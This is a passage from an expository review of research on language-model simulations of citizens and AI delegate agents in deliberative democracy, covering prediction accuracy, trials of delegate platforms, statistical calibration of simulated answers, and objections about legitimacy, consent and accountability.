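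The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, and several others were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gudiño and colleagues also tested the models against a stricter baseline, a "bundle rule" which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also got 65 to 77% of choices right when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule can't make a prediction.

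The models had therefore learned something about people's preferences beyond party loyalty, but even the best one was wrong on almost one choice in four. In this test, the models were given only a volunteer's political orientation and a few demographic facts, so two people with the same profile would get the same prediction even if they disagreed. The 76.7% therefore measures how well a model predicts the choices of a type of citizen. An agent that had interviewed its user might do better.

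All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for people with a college education than for those without. If everyone had such an agent, the agents would misstate the views of some groups more often than those of others. The order of the two proposals also affected the answers, and in some cases a model gave consistent answers less than 70% of the time when the order changed.

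Predictions of the group's overall preferences were more useful, although a person's agent could still vote against that person's wishes. A random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for only around 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for some of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. These figures apply to the volunteers, who were not a sample of Brazil's population.

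Gudiño and colleagues conclude that language models are not ready for full use in such a system. The models they used are now old, but Gudiño-Rosero's 2026 thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, still argues that an agent must represent a citizen accurately enough before it can extend that citizen's participation.

### Delegates in public use

Habermolt, the public platform from Low and colleagues, lets agents take part without waiting for that standard. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* illustrates the appeal with a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase while most tenants are elsewhere. By May 2026, the platform had 159 agents and had held 140 deliberations.

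A user can send her agent to a particular deliberation, after it interviews her on the topic. The agent can also join deliberations on its own at intervals she sets, relying on its notes about her. In either case, it writes an opinion on her behalf and ranks a list of possible consensus statements, to which it may add its own. The platform picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares every pair of statements by how many agents prefer each. The agents can read one another's opinions but don't talk to one another, so the process is closer to a vote on written proposals than to a discussion.

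Low and colleagues checked how alike the opinions in each deliberation were. They turned every opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}.$$

Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1. The average score was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

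Low and colleagues suspect that agents give the model's usual answer on a topic instead of using the information they have about their users. Almost all the agents in that deliberation had notes about their users, and across the platform longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747).

The evidence for the value of interviews is thin. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, compared with 766 that agents wrote on their own. People who complete an interview may also hold stronger or more unusual views, or may choose more divisive topics. And the agents' opinions may be similar because users really agree. To find out, researchers would have to show users the opinions and ask whether they were accurate.

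Low and colleagues compared ways of producing a consensus statement, but they used two language models as judges. In one method, a single model read all the opinions and wrote a statement, with instructions to be specific. When the judges compared this statement with a standard one for how well it matched the agents' opinions, one judge preferred it in only 26% of its clear verdicts, but the other preferred it in 87%. When the judges disagree this much, only the users can say which statement represents them.

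### 746 people and their agents

The largest trial with human participants is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. Its "pluralistic agents" are delegate agents that discuss AI policy. Anthis and colleagues first had the agents write rules for governing swarms of AI agents, using simulated people in place of real users. All 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. They then had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for another.

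In the main trial, 746 Americans each went through three processes in random order, with a randomly chosen topic for each. In one, they discussed the budget themselves with four AI personas. In another, an agent asked them three questions and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them, read mock interviews with four personas, and then wrote the budget without any discussion.

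Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Most preferred taking part themselves to either alternative. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, the agent closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and taking part, but only a little more than half on the rating out of 10. Participants rated the agent process almost as fair as taking part, and the difference was not statistically significant.

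Participants in the trial talked to four AI personas, and some found the conversation hard to keep up with. They were evenly split when asked to compare the agents with a discussion among humans, but the trial included no such discussion, so they had to imagine one.

Participants generally said that their agent had represented their opinions accurately. This is encouraging, but it is their impression of a short discussion rather than a comparison with what they would have said in it. Satisfaction is a poor guide to how well an agent represents someone, because participants' views on accuracy explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between using an agent and taking part. People may like having their say, and one participant complained of having "no agency" after the short interview.

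Participants also revised their own budgets after each process, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part and 13.9 when an agent did. Some of this is probably inconsistency, since people rarely give the same percentages twice. The trial had no condition in which participants only answered again, so it can't show how much. The 1.5-point difference is better evidence, and suggests that people learn or reconsider a little more when they take part themselves.

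To find out what gives an agent influence, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 more deliberations without any humans. They compared the budget each simulated person wanted, $p$, with the one the group adopted, $g$:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4} |p_i - g_i|.$$

If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives each priority 25, the similarity is 80. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, gave numbers or spoke later. Those running on Claude-Opus-5 had more influence than those running on any of the other four models. A second experiment with 6,000 deliberations, using only Google's Gemini models, gave similar results. The table shows how much each factor raised similarity in that second experiment. The figures for message length and cooperation are the average effect of one step multiplied by the full range tested.

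| Difference | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the group rather than not | 6.2 |
| Messages of 100 words rather than 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative rather than most | 3.1 |
| Stating preferences in numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking last in each round rather than first | 1.8 |

The influence an agent gains by writing long messages instead of very short ones is therefore more than half of what a person gains by having an agent in the group. Agents told to exaggerate their numbers had no advantage over agents that stated them honestly, and a more analytical style had no detectable effect.

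Anthis and colleagues point out that someone with detailed, firm views might reasonably want a more talkative or stubborn agent. But users who discover these settings could gain influence without better arguments, and 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation. Agents wrote short messages in the human trial, so the evidence for the effect of length comes entirely from simulated people. Human participants whose agents were less cooperative liked the agent process more, relative to taking part themselves. If users can choose, many may pick a stubborn agent, and a group of stubborn agents may not deliberate well.

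### What a right of correction changes

Jarrett and colleagues came closest to measuring whether a delegate agent says what its person would have said in the same discussion. They compared the agents' criticisms with those the same people had written, and fine-tuning made them more similar. But language models judged the similarity, and the comparison covered only the criticism step. Researchers could test a whole discussion by pausing it at several points, asking the person privately what she would say or accept, and comparing her answers with the agent's. They would also need to ask her some questions twice to allow for her own inconsistency, as Park and colleagues did with their digital twins.

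If a person can correct her delegate agent's text before it counts, though, the agent doesn't have to predict her perfectly. A simulated shopkeeper in a population simulation, by contrast, is accurate only if the model guessed right. Once the person approves her agent's text, it is her position, just as a letter drafted by an assistant is hers once she signs it. The validity of the result then depends on whether she saw the text, understood it and had time to change it.

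Correction only helps to the extent that people use it. Suppose an agent misstates its user in a share $e$ of its contributions, she reviews a share $r$ of them, and she notices a share $c$ of the errors in those she reviews. The share that stays wrong is

$$e(1 - rc).$$

If 20% of contributions contain errors and a user reviews one in ten, 18% remain wrong even if she catches every mistake she sees. On Habermolt, only 8 of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one, although the platform sends a weekly email about a contribution that may need checking. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked, and these cases are indistinguishable if the platform treats silence as approval.

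When a Habermolt user corrects an opinion, the change usually reaches her agent's notes and so affects what it writes later. But it doesn't change similar opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere, which she would have to find and fix one by one. The more often the agent acts for her, the more of this work she has, even though the platform is meant to save her effort.

Researchers also can't treat every correction as evidence that the agent made an error. A user may edit an opinion because the agent got her wrong or because the winning statement changed her mind, and Habermolt doesn't record which. Low and colleagues suggest asking users for the reason when they make the edit. The answers would give an estimate of how often agents misrepresent people, but only for the users who check. If those users have more time or more interest in politics than the rest, their agents will become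 more accurate while other users' agents don't improve.

The personas at the student assembly and in the Dutch discussions have no such user. An organiser could show the small business owner persona's questions to several real owners, who might spot mistakes or add a problem the model had missed. Their corrections would improve the list of arguments, but they couldn't approve it on behalf of owners who weren't asked.

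## When simulated data can support a claim about people

A small random sample of people can support an estimate about a whole population, as in an opinion poll. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers can combine human data with simulated answers and still draw valid conclusions about people. It compares three approaches. In validate-then-simulate, a researcher shows that a model matches people on one task, then relies on the model alone for another. In simulate-then-validate, she uses a model to pick out promising ideas, then tests those on people. In calibration, she collects human and simulated answers to the same question and uses the differences to correct the simulated total. The paper argues that only calibration offers the statistical guarantees scientists expect from a study meant to confirm a hypothesis.

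### Trusting a model because it was right before

Researchers often generalise from one successful comparison. Hullman and colleagues cite a team that found that models play trust games much as people do, and that concluded from this that researchers could use models to study human trust more broadly. Others have proposed uses where nobody could check the answers, such as simulating people from the past or giving simulated people questionnaires too long for real people.

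Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, tested how far success on one task carries over to others. They reran 12 well-known psychology and economics studies with ten models and scored how likely the human and simulated evidence were to agree on whether an effect exists and in which direction. Claude Haiku 4.5, told to act as a human participant, scored 0.62 out of 1 on social psychology but 0.26 on strategic games. When the human study found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. Most of the ten models are small or cheap, so stronger ones may do better, but the uneven scores are a reason not to generalise from one task.

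A better model would not solve the underlying problem. Hullman and colleagues draw on Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), who set out two conditions under which a model's answers can replace human ones.

One condition is that the model was not trained on the cases used to test it, since recall would inflate its score. The companies behind the largest models rarely publish their training data, so researchers must either use models with open data or test on events that happened after training ended. Changing the names in a past case, as Jang and colleagues did with the Korean reactors, makes recall less likely but can't exclude it. Researchers can also list every case of interest, such as all versions of an economic game, and test the model on a random selection. Recall then doesn't bias the score, because the tested cases are typical of the rest. But nobody can list all the questions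 that governments might put to future assemblies.

The other condition is that swapping human answers for simulated ones leaves unchanged the averages that define whatever the researcher wants to measure. Small errors can violate it. Suppose a town has equal numbers of pensioners and shopkeepers, and a simulation overstates support for closing the main street by 10 points among pensioners and understates it by 10 among shopkeepers. The total is exactly right, but the difference between the groups is wrong by 20 points. In general,

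$$\text{simulated difference} = \text{true difference} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)},$$

where $Z$ is 1 for a pensioner and 0 for a shopkeeper, and $\varepsilon$ is the model's error. Here the covariance is 5 and the variance 0.25, which gives the 20 points. High accuracy is no protection. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

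A good record on past questions can't show that this condition holds for a new one, because the errors may be different. GPT-6-sol's Korean personas overstated support for easier housing loans by 45 points and understated support for tax benefits by the same amount. Using the housing error to correct the tax answer would have made that answer worse. A researcher needs human answers to the new question to measure the model's error on it.

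Models have a better record at predicting the effects of survey experiments, where a constant bias cancels out. Perkowski (2025), whose analysis Hullman and colleagues summarise, states that the bias must be the same with and without the treatment. Simulated deliberation seems to violate this requirement. Jang and colleagues' agents moved from an equal split to a large majority even in sealed monologues, so the model's bias probably grows as agents talk. Subtracting the survey results before the discussion from those after it would leave that growth in the result.

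### Simulating first and testing on people

A simulation carries less risk if researchers use it only to decide what to test on people. An organiser might have a hundred ideas for changing how an assembly works but only enough money to try five. Simulating all hundred could help the organiser choose those five and expose practical faults, such as an instruction that participants are likely to misunderstand.

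The simulation helps the organiser choose only if it is more likely to select good ideas than bad ones. Cui, Li and Zhou found that GPT-4 reproduced about three quarters of real effects, but also showed effects in roughly 70% of the cases where there was none. Suppose 10 of the organiser's 100 ideas would work. A simulation with those error rates would select 7 or 8 of them, along with 63 of the 90 that wouldn't. Only about 11% of the selected ideas would be good, compared with 10% if she had picked at random.

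Ranking ideas by the size of their simulated effects may work better than sorting them into successes and failures. Hullman and colleagues expect such rankings to be coarser than they look, and suggest that researchers publish how they used simulations alongside the human results, so that others can see how useful the rankings are. Testing the favoured ideas on people will reveal which of them are bad, but won't reveal whether any of the rejected ideas were good. Testing a few rejected ideas as well would at least show how often the simulation misses good ones.

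### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Calibration begins with a random sample of real people. Researchers record each person's answer and have the model answer the same question as that person. They then take the average simulated answer for the whole population and add the average difference between the human and simulated answers in the sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j}_{\text{average simulated answer}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - s_i)}_{\text{average human-minus-simulated difference}}$$

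Here $s_j$ is the simulated answer for person $j$ in the large set of $N$ people, and $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the real and simulated answers for person $i$ in the sample of $n$ people. Suppose a model simulates answers for 10,000 residents, and 85% of those answers support closing the street. In a random sample of 200 other residents, 52% support the plan, but 83% of the model's answers for those same residents do. The real answers average 31 points lower than the simulated ones, so the corrected estimate is 85% minus 31 points, or 54%.

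The correction works however biased the model is. If true support is $\mu$ and the model overstates it by $b$ on average, the expected value of the estimate is

$$(\mu + b) + \big(\mu - (\mu + b)\big) = \mu.$$

Any single sample can still be unrepresentative by chance, as in an ordinary poll. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. Survey researchers used essentially the same estimator decades before language models existed, with other cheap sources of information in place of the model.

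The method requires a human sample from the population that the estimate is about, since a correction based on students applies only to students. Researchers can reweight a sample that differs from the population in known ways. The people in the sample must answer the same question as the model, and researchers must simulate them exactly as they simulate everyone else. If the model has long interviews with the 200 but only a line of demographics for each of the 10,000, the differences measured in the sample will understate the differences in the rest. The large set must also match the population's make-up.

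The correction applies only to the total. The 31 points might be an average of 50 for shopkeepers and 12 for pensioners, and finding this out would require enough human answers from each group. The correction also cannot supply missing arguments.

### When the correction saves money

A simulation with very noisy answers can make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone. To prevent this, statisticians give the simulated answers a weight $\lambda$:

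$$\text{estimate} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{s}_{\text{all}} - \bar{s}_{\text{sample}}).$$

With a weight of 0, the estimate is the human average $\bar{h}$. With a weight of 1, the formula is the same as the one above, and the town's estimate is 52 + (85 − 83) = 54%. The simulation contributes only the 2-point difference, which suggests that the 200 people in the sample are slightly less favourable than residents in general.

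How much precision this adds depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the human and simulated answers. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with the best weight and far more simulated answers than human ones, $n$ people give about the precision of

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

people without a simulation. The correlation measures whether the people for whom the model predicts support are the ones who really support the plan. The Columbia twins' answers had an average correlation with their humans' of less than 0.20, so on a typical question 1,000 people with such twins would be worth at most 1,042. If a flattened simulation gives everyone the same answer, there is no variation to correlate and no gain.

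Rare opinions are especially hard to predict well enough to replace many human responses. In one of Chen and colleagues' medical examples, 1.8% of skin-lesion images showed melanoma. The best of three classifiers distinguished these images from the rest fairly well, but it reduced the number of confirmed diagnoses needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. An organiser estimating an opinion held by 2% of residents could expect a similarly small reduction in the number of human responses needed.

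The gains from simulated people have been modest so far. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave results no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found that even a small human sample can reduce the bias that comes from the choice of prompt or model, but according to Hullman and colleagues, the effective sample size grew by no more than 14%. Better models should help, but people's inconsistency limits how well any method can predict them.

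A gain of 13% saves about one interview in nine. That could be worthwhile when each interview is expensive, as in a survey of homeless people, but it may not justify the work of building a simulation for an ordinary town survey. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers who have collected enough human answers to measure the bias would be just as satisfied with those answers alone. The town's 200 answers already give an estimate of 52%, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

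### Ten real assemblies

None of these papers applies calibration to deliberation. The calculation below extends their formulas to it and is not a published result.

The main difficulty is that members of an assembly hear the same speakers and influence one another, so their changes of opinion are not independent. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) shows how much ignoring such dependence can matter. In its data on politicians' appearances in television news, standard 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time. The paper's corrected method restores 95% coverage, but its guarantee depends on having many separate groups. For a claim about what deliberation does to opinion, ten assemblies of 150 members are therefore ten observations rather than 1,500. Counting small discussion groups separately doesn't solve the problem. The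 Korean panel had about 50, but they all shared one set of speakers and one briefing book.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much assemblies of a certain kind change support for a proposal on average. She has results from ten real assemblies, has simulated the same ten, and can simulate as many others as she likes. If the simulated and real changes have a correlation of 0.5, an optimally weighted correction makes her estimate as precise as one from about 13 real assemblies, or 10/(1 − 0.5²). With a correlation of 0.9, it is as precise as one from about 53, or 10/(1 − 0.9²). At the OECD's average cost of €1.8 million per assembly, running even three more real assemblies would cost more than €5 million.

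But the best weight depends on the correlation, which she has to estimate from only ten cases. If she observes a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.86. If she observes 0.9, the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.98, so her ten assemblies could be as informative as 16 or as more than 200.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the price of this uncertainty. For normally distributed results and unlimited simulations, their formula implies that $n$ real cases are worth

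$$\frac{n(n-1)}{n-(n-2)\rho^2}$$

cases when the researcher estimates the weight from the same data. The table applies this to ten assemblies. The last column is for a more cautious method, in which she estimates the weight from five assemblies, applies it to the other five, then swaps the two halves and averages the results.

| True correlation | Best weight known | Weight estimated from all ten | Weight estimated from halves |
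|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 26 | 16 |

A researcher who uses a useless simulation ends up worse off than if she had ignored it. The correlation must exceed about 0.35 for the correction to help, or about 0.58 if she splits the data. Splitting still has an advantage, because the unsplit method can produce intervals that are too narrow. In an experiment by Mani and colleagues with 20 human-labelled cases, those intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Chen and colleagues' approximation is also weakest with fewer than about 25 human cases.

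These figures assume that the ten assemblies are a random sample of the kind of assembly she is interested in. But governments choose which questions to send to an assembly, and may avoid questions whose answers they fear. She also needs a common scale to compare assemblies on different subjects, such as the change in support for the sponsor's preferred option.

If the model was trained on the ten published results and reproduces them, the average human-minus-simulated difference will be close to zero. She will then make almost no correction, and the model's full bias will remain in its simulations of assemblies that aren't in its training data. The safest procedure is to run and publish each simulation before the real assembly meets.

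An official usually wants to know what one particular assembly would decide, which can't be determined from a precise average. Suppose changes in support vary between assemblies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Someone who predicts the average change every time will have a typical error of 10 points. If simulated and actual changes are known to have a correlation of 0.5, using the simulation reduces this error to $10\sqrt{1-0.25}$, or 8.7 points. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 4.4. Nobody knows the real correlation, and it can't be calculated from the Korean poll alone because that is a single case.

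### Human data for each claim

Rountree and Gastil list four things that researchers should validate in a simulated deliberation. For the representation of participants, they suggest studying the public debate, interviewing a diverse set of people, and checking the simulation for major gaps and stereotypes. For group dynamics, they would compare shifts in simulated groups with those in deliberation experiments, which suggest that people become less polarised after considering diverse arguments. For individual dynamics, they would check whether agents change their opinions as people do. In people, these changes tend to accompany gains in knowledge. For the quality of judgements, they would test whether changing irrelevant details, such as the emotional tone of an appeal, alters factual judgements.

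Reproducing a known pattern is a weak test of whether a simulation captures group dynamics. A group of agents will become less polarised if the model draws them all towards the same answer, and a well-documented pattern is probably in the model's training data. The comparison with human groups has to include the size of the change on particular questions whose results could not have been in that data.

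The quality of a simulation's judgements is separate from its resemblance to people. Real citizens are sometimes swayed by an emotional appeal, so a simulation that resists it may reason better than a real assembly but predict its behaviour less accurately. The table therefore omits the question about quality of judgement and matches the other questions to the four claims that an official could make from a simulation. Rountree and Gastil don't ask about agents that speak for a particular person, since the participants in their demonstration are invented.

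| Claim | Rountree and Gastil's question | Human data needed | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation surfaces arguments | Does it represent the range of perspectives on the issue? | Interviews or open-ended answers from residents, including people whom surveys seldom reach | Residents give important reasons that no agent raised |
| The simulation matches the population's opinions | Does it represent participants without bias or stereotypes? | A random-sample survey with the same questions and enough answers from each group | The totals, the spread within groups or the differences between groups are wrong |
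| The simulation reproduces how discussion changes opinions | Are the changes in groups and individuals authentic? | Surveys before and after many real deliberations whose results the model can't have read, plus similar people who did not deliberate | Real and simulated changes differ in direction or size, or agents change just as much in sealed monologues |
| An agent speaks for a particular person | None | The person's own private answers at several points in the same discussion, with some questions asked twice | The agent contradicts the person more often than she contradicts herself |

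## Representation, consent and accountability

Even if a simulation passed all of these tests and reliably predicted what a citizens' assembly would decide about closing the main street, residents could object to an official acting on the result. They took no part in the process, may never have agreed to be simulated, and may not know whom to hold responsible if the decision harms them.

### Deferring to an assembly that never met

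Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, explains the objection that Rountree and Gastil borrow from her. She accepts delegation and opposes only shortcuts that bypass political discussion among citizens and expect them to defer blindly. People defer blindly, in her sense, when they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would make if they were informed and had thought about it. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but a voter who knows little about pensions and chooses a party that shares her values does not. According to *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, Lafont finds blind deference, in her book, in proposals to hand decisions to majorities, experts and randomly selected citizens.

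The objection therefore applies to real minipublics too. Lafont argues that if 60% of an assembly votes to close the street, a resident who wasn't there has no more reason to think that the majority shares her values than that the minority does. A perfectly accurate simulation would have the same problem, because it would reproduce the same 60% majority.

Even a decision that is probably correct has to be justified to the people it binds. They have an equal right to help make the laws the state enforces on them, so the majority owes those who disagree reasons that address their actual views, however mistaken those views seem. People also can't make a decision their own just by learning that it is correct. Someone might accept gene editing of embryos because she thinks it is harmless, or because she thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, and each reason commits her to different views on other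 questions. Nobody else can work out for her which of her beliefs have to change. When one agent in a simulated discussion answers another's objection, the people those agents represent haven't received that answer, however good it is.

Lafont's definition still leaves room for simulation. Replying to the political theorist Robert Goodin, she concedes that a citizen is not deferring blindly if she accepts majority rule because a proof has convinced her that it will most often get her what she wants. By the same test, a resident is not deferring blindly if she has good evidence that her delegate agent takes the positions she would take. Lafont's claim about majorities also seems too strong when the result is lopsided. If 90% of a random sample ended up in favour, a resident with no view of her own has some reason to expect that she would have agreed.

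It isn't enough for an agent to predict a resident's position correctly, because she still lacks the reasons for it. The freedom to switch the agent off wouldn't be enough either. Lafont compares such revocable consent to authorising a dictator whom the citizens can later dismiss. Lafont's concern is control over the content of decisions, and a delegate agent's user has that control only if she can correct the agent and does so.

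Rountree and Gastil want simulation only as a complement to human deliberation. They compare it to a minipublic that helps the wider public think, a role Lafont welcomes. She wants minipublics to give voters the main reasons before a referendum, examine new issues and help campaigners challenge existing policy. A simulation could help supply these reasons, since a voter can judge an argument on its merits whatever its source. It would be much less useful to campaigners, because a group that cites a real assembly can point to ordinary people who heard both sides and came to share the group's view, but if it cites a simulation, its opponents can run another with different personas.

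### What people gain by taking part

Studies have found that people gain knowledge, political confidence, trust and public spirit by deliberating. Even an accurate simulation can't give residents these benefits.

Very few people get these benefits from minipublics, though. An assembly of 150 in a city of 500,000 includes 0.03% of the residents. Rountree and Gastil draw an analogy with jury service, which can make people more engaged citizens. Jury trials have become less common, so a simulated jury with only some of the benefits would still have some value for people who never serve on a real one.

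This reply holds when a person talks with the agents, as in a classroom exercise, but not when a council runs the agents without human participants and reads the summary. How much people gain from talking to agents is also uncertain. Early studies found that people told chatbots less about themselves than they told other people and made less effort to clear up misunderstandings with them, but those chatbots were far cruder than today's.

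### Speaking for people who are absent

Rountree and Gastil would still add personas to a low-stakes discussion if recruitment falls short, because some perspectives would otherwise be missing. They also want facilitators to ask the human participants to respond to the personas' points, which people could easily ignore.

These conditions are sensible, but the organiser decides whether the stakes are low and whether she has tried hard enough to recruit. Because a persona costs almost nothing, she has a reason to stop recruiting sooner. One of the students who tested *The Empty Chair* had the same worry.

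Lafont criticises the idea that assembly members represent other citizens by being like them, because it assumes that the people they stand for all want the same thing. Using a persona of "a disabled resident" relies on a similar assumption, and the problem is worse because models tend to understate the differences within groups. Even a perfectly realistic persona would be only one possible disabled resident, chosen by the organiser or the model.

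Lafont also discusses a survey by Pow, van Dijk and Marien on what makes an assembly legitimate to people who weren't in it. Respondents wanted it to include both citizens who shared the trait most relevant to the issue and people from the opposing camp. The survey didn't cover personas, but it suggests that people care about who takes part as well as which arguments come up.

Flechtner distinguishes between using a model as a tool for human reasoning and giving its contributions weight of their own. On this view, a persona can be useful for raising the question of whether a wheelchair user could still reach the pharmacy, but it can't establish whether wheelchair users would accept the council's answer.

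### Three preconditions for policy use

Accuracy can also make a simulation more dangerous. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) gives two examples. A simulation of the crowd at a large event could help planners find weak points in an evacuation, or help an attacker cause as much harm as possible. A simulation of how immigrants behave could help a government design better support for employment, housing and healthcare. It could also help nativist leaders find the most effective strategy for deportations, or supply forecasts to justify unequal treatment. In both examples, whether the simulation helps or harms people depends on who uses it and what power they have over the people simulated.

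Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for letting a simulation inform consequential decisions:

1. **Do not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs.** Predictions broken down by traits such as race, income, immigration status or disability should not play a significant role in policy unless developers have checked them against what the communities report about their own experience, as well as against historical data. The communities must also help produce the data used to calibrate the model, and the developers must disclose which differences within a group the model can't capture. Otherwise, they should limit the simulation to populations they can validate and state prominently in the policy record that it doesn't apply to the others.
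2. **Do not simulate populations without their participation.** Before anyone builds the model, the affected communities should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour. They should take part in validation, where a mismatch between the model and their reports counts as a failure of the model. Before the results inform a recommendation, they should get them in plain language, with an account of what the model leaves out and a formal opportunity to contest the interpretation.
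3. **Do not simulate without accountability.** The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, chose the scenarios and validated the results. Whoever commissions it should not control the validation, and affected people need a defined way to challenge its use.

The first precondition rests on the argument that historical data about marginalised groups are themselves a product of discrimination. A forecast based on them can turn an injustice into a technical finding, which later modellers may use as a baseline. Luo and colleagues conclude that no independent ground truth exists for such groups, but this seems too strong. Researchers can check a forecast of how many immigrants will apply for a benefit under the current rules against the number who do. However, the data can't show how many would apply if they had never had reason to fear the authorities. The fallback is to leave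 out groups for which developers can't validate forecasts, but an official may then plan around the groups that remain.

The third precondition addresses a legal problem. In the United States, people can challenge a policy that burdens a protected group more than others, but they need to trace the policy to a decision by an identifiable person or body. If a simulation with undisclosed settings influenced the policy, the developer, the agency that commissioned it and the policymaker can each blame the others.

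Individual consent can't replace a community's participation. If a thousand immigrants agree to interviews, a model built from their answers may predict the behaviour of many others who refused or were never asked. Removing names protects the thousand from exposure, but a government that wants to deport immigrants could still use the model against the wider group. Luo and colleagues leave open who may agree or refuse on a community's behalf, which is a serious gap when its members disagree.

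Simulations also pose risks to individuals, and Rountree and Gastil consider privacy the hardest problem to manage. A model may reproduce details of real people when it invents a persona, and personal stories that people tell in a mixed discussion may end up in future training data. Rountree and Gastil therefore recommend models that aren't trained on users' conversations. Making simulations more accurate increases the risk to privacy. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) points out that better-grounded simulations need more personal data, which in politics can include people's opinions.

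To make the preconditions checkable, Luo and colleagues ask developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports", modelled on the documents that some developers release with AI models and datasets. A report would cover these questions:

- Who built the simulation, how, and whom did they consult?
- How did they validate it, and why was that sufficient?
- Who should interpret the results, and how should people use them?
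- Where has it been used, and what succeeded or failed?

Developers would update the report with each new use, which would help an official notice, for example, that a simulation built for evacuations was now informing immigration policy. But developers would be reporting on their own products, so the reports don't replace independent validation.

### Does participation cancel the savings?

The second precondition requires officials to gather people together, which is the expense that simulation is meant to avoid. Simulation saves money largely by leaving people out. According to Novelli and colleagues, the computing for a digital twin is increasingly affordable, but collecting social data can take a lot of manual work and keeping participants engaged is expensive.

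How much of the saving survives depends on how often the simulation can be reused. Let $B$ be the cost of building it with the community, $P$ the cost of involving residents in each new question, and $k$ the number of questions. If computing is almost free, the average cost per question is

$$\frac{B}{k} + P.$$

Suppose that building the simulation costs €300,000 and involving residents costs €20,000 per question. Using it once would cost €320,000, far less than the €1.8 million for an average citizens' assembly in the OECD's figures. An average citizens' jury costs only €67,000, though, so the simulation would cost less in total than juries only if the town used it for at least seven questions. If involving residents properly costs €67,000 per question, the simulation would always cost more. The town would also already be paying for residents to meet and discuss the issue, so it could ask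 them directly what they think.

These costs are invented, but the pattern should hold more widely. Participation removes most of simulation's advantage for a single local question, but much less for an emergency team that reuses one simulation for years. It has little effect on facilitator training or classroom practice, since Luo and colleagues' preconditions concern consequential decisions.

Speed is harder to preserve when communities help design the simulation. Li and colleagues worked with only five planners on their stadium simulation, and it took 16 months. Rountree and Gastil describe a health official who has 72 hours to consult the public about a new virus. She could not design a simulation with communities in that time, but she could do it in advance, and the reactions she gathers to the draft would give people a chance to contest it. However, the communities would have agreed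 to the simulation's assumptions before anyone knew about the virus.

### Simulated focus groups in political campaigns

Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt these simulations slowly, partly because elected officials fear being blamed for a faulty one. They hope voluntary guidelines can work while the community of developers is still small. Political campaigns have moved faster. A campaign strategist quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (2023) had tried focus groups of simulated swing voters and Trump supporters the year before, and thought their answers indistinguishable from real people's. By April 2026, Republican strategists were simulating voters' attitudes to events such as the Iran war, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Democrats were slower, and many of their operatives worried about privacy.

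In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, published in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, Greenwood (2026) accepts that simulated respondents may offer some useful predictions but regards them as fundamentally different from people.

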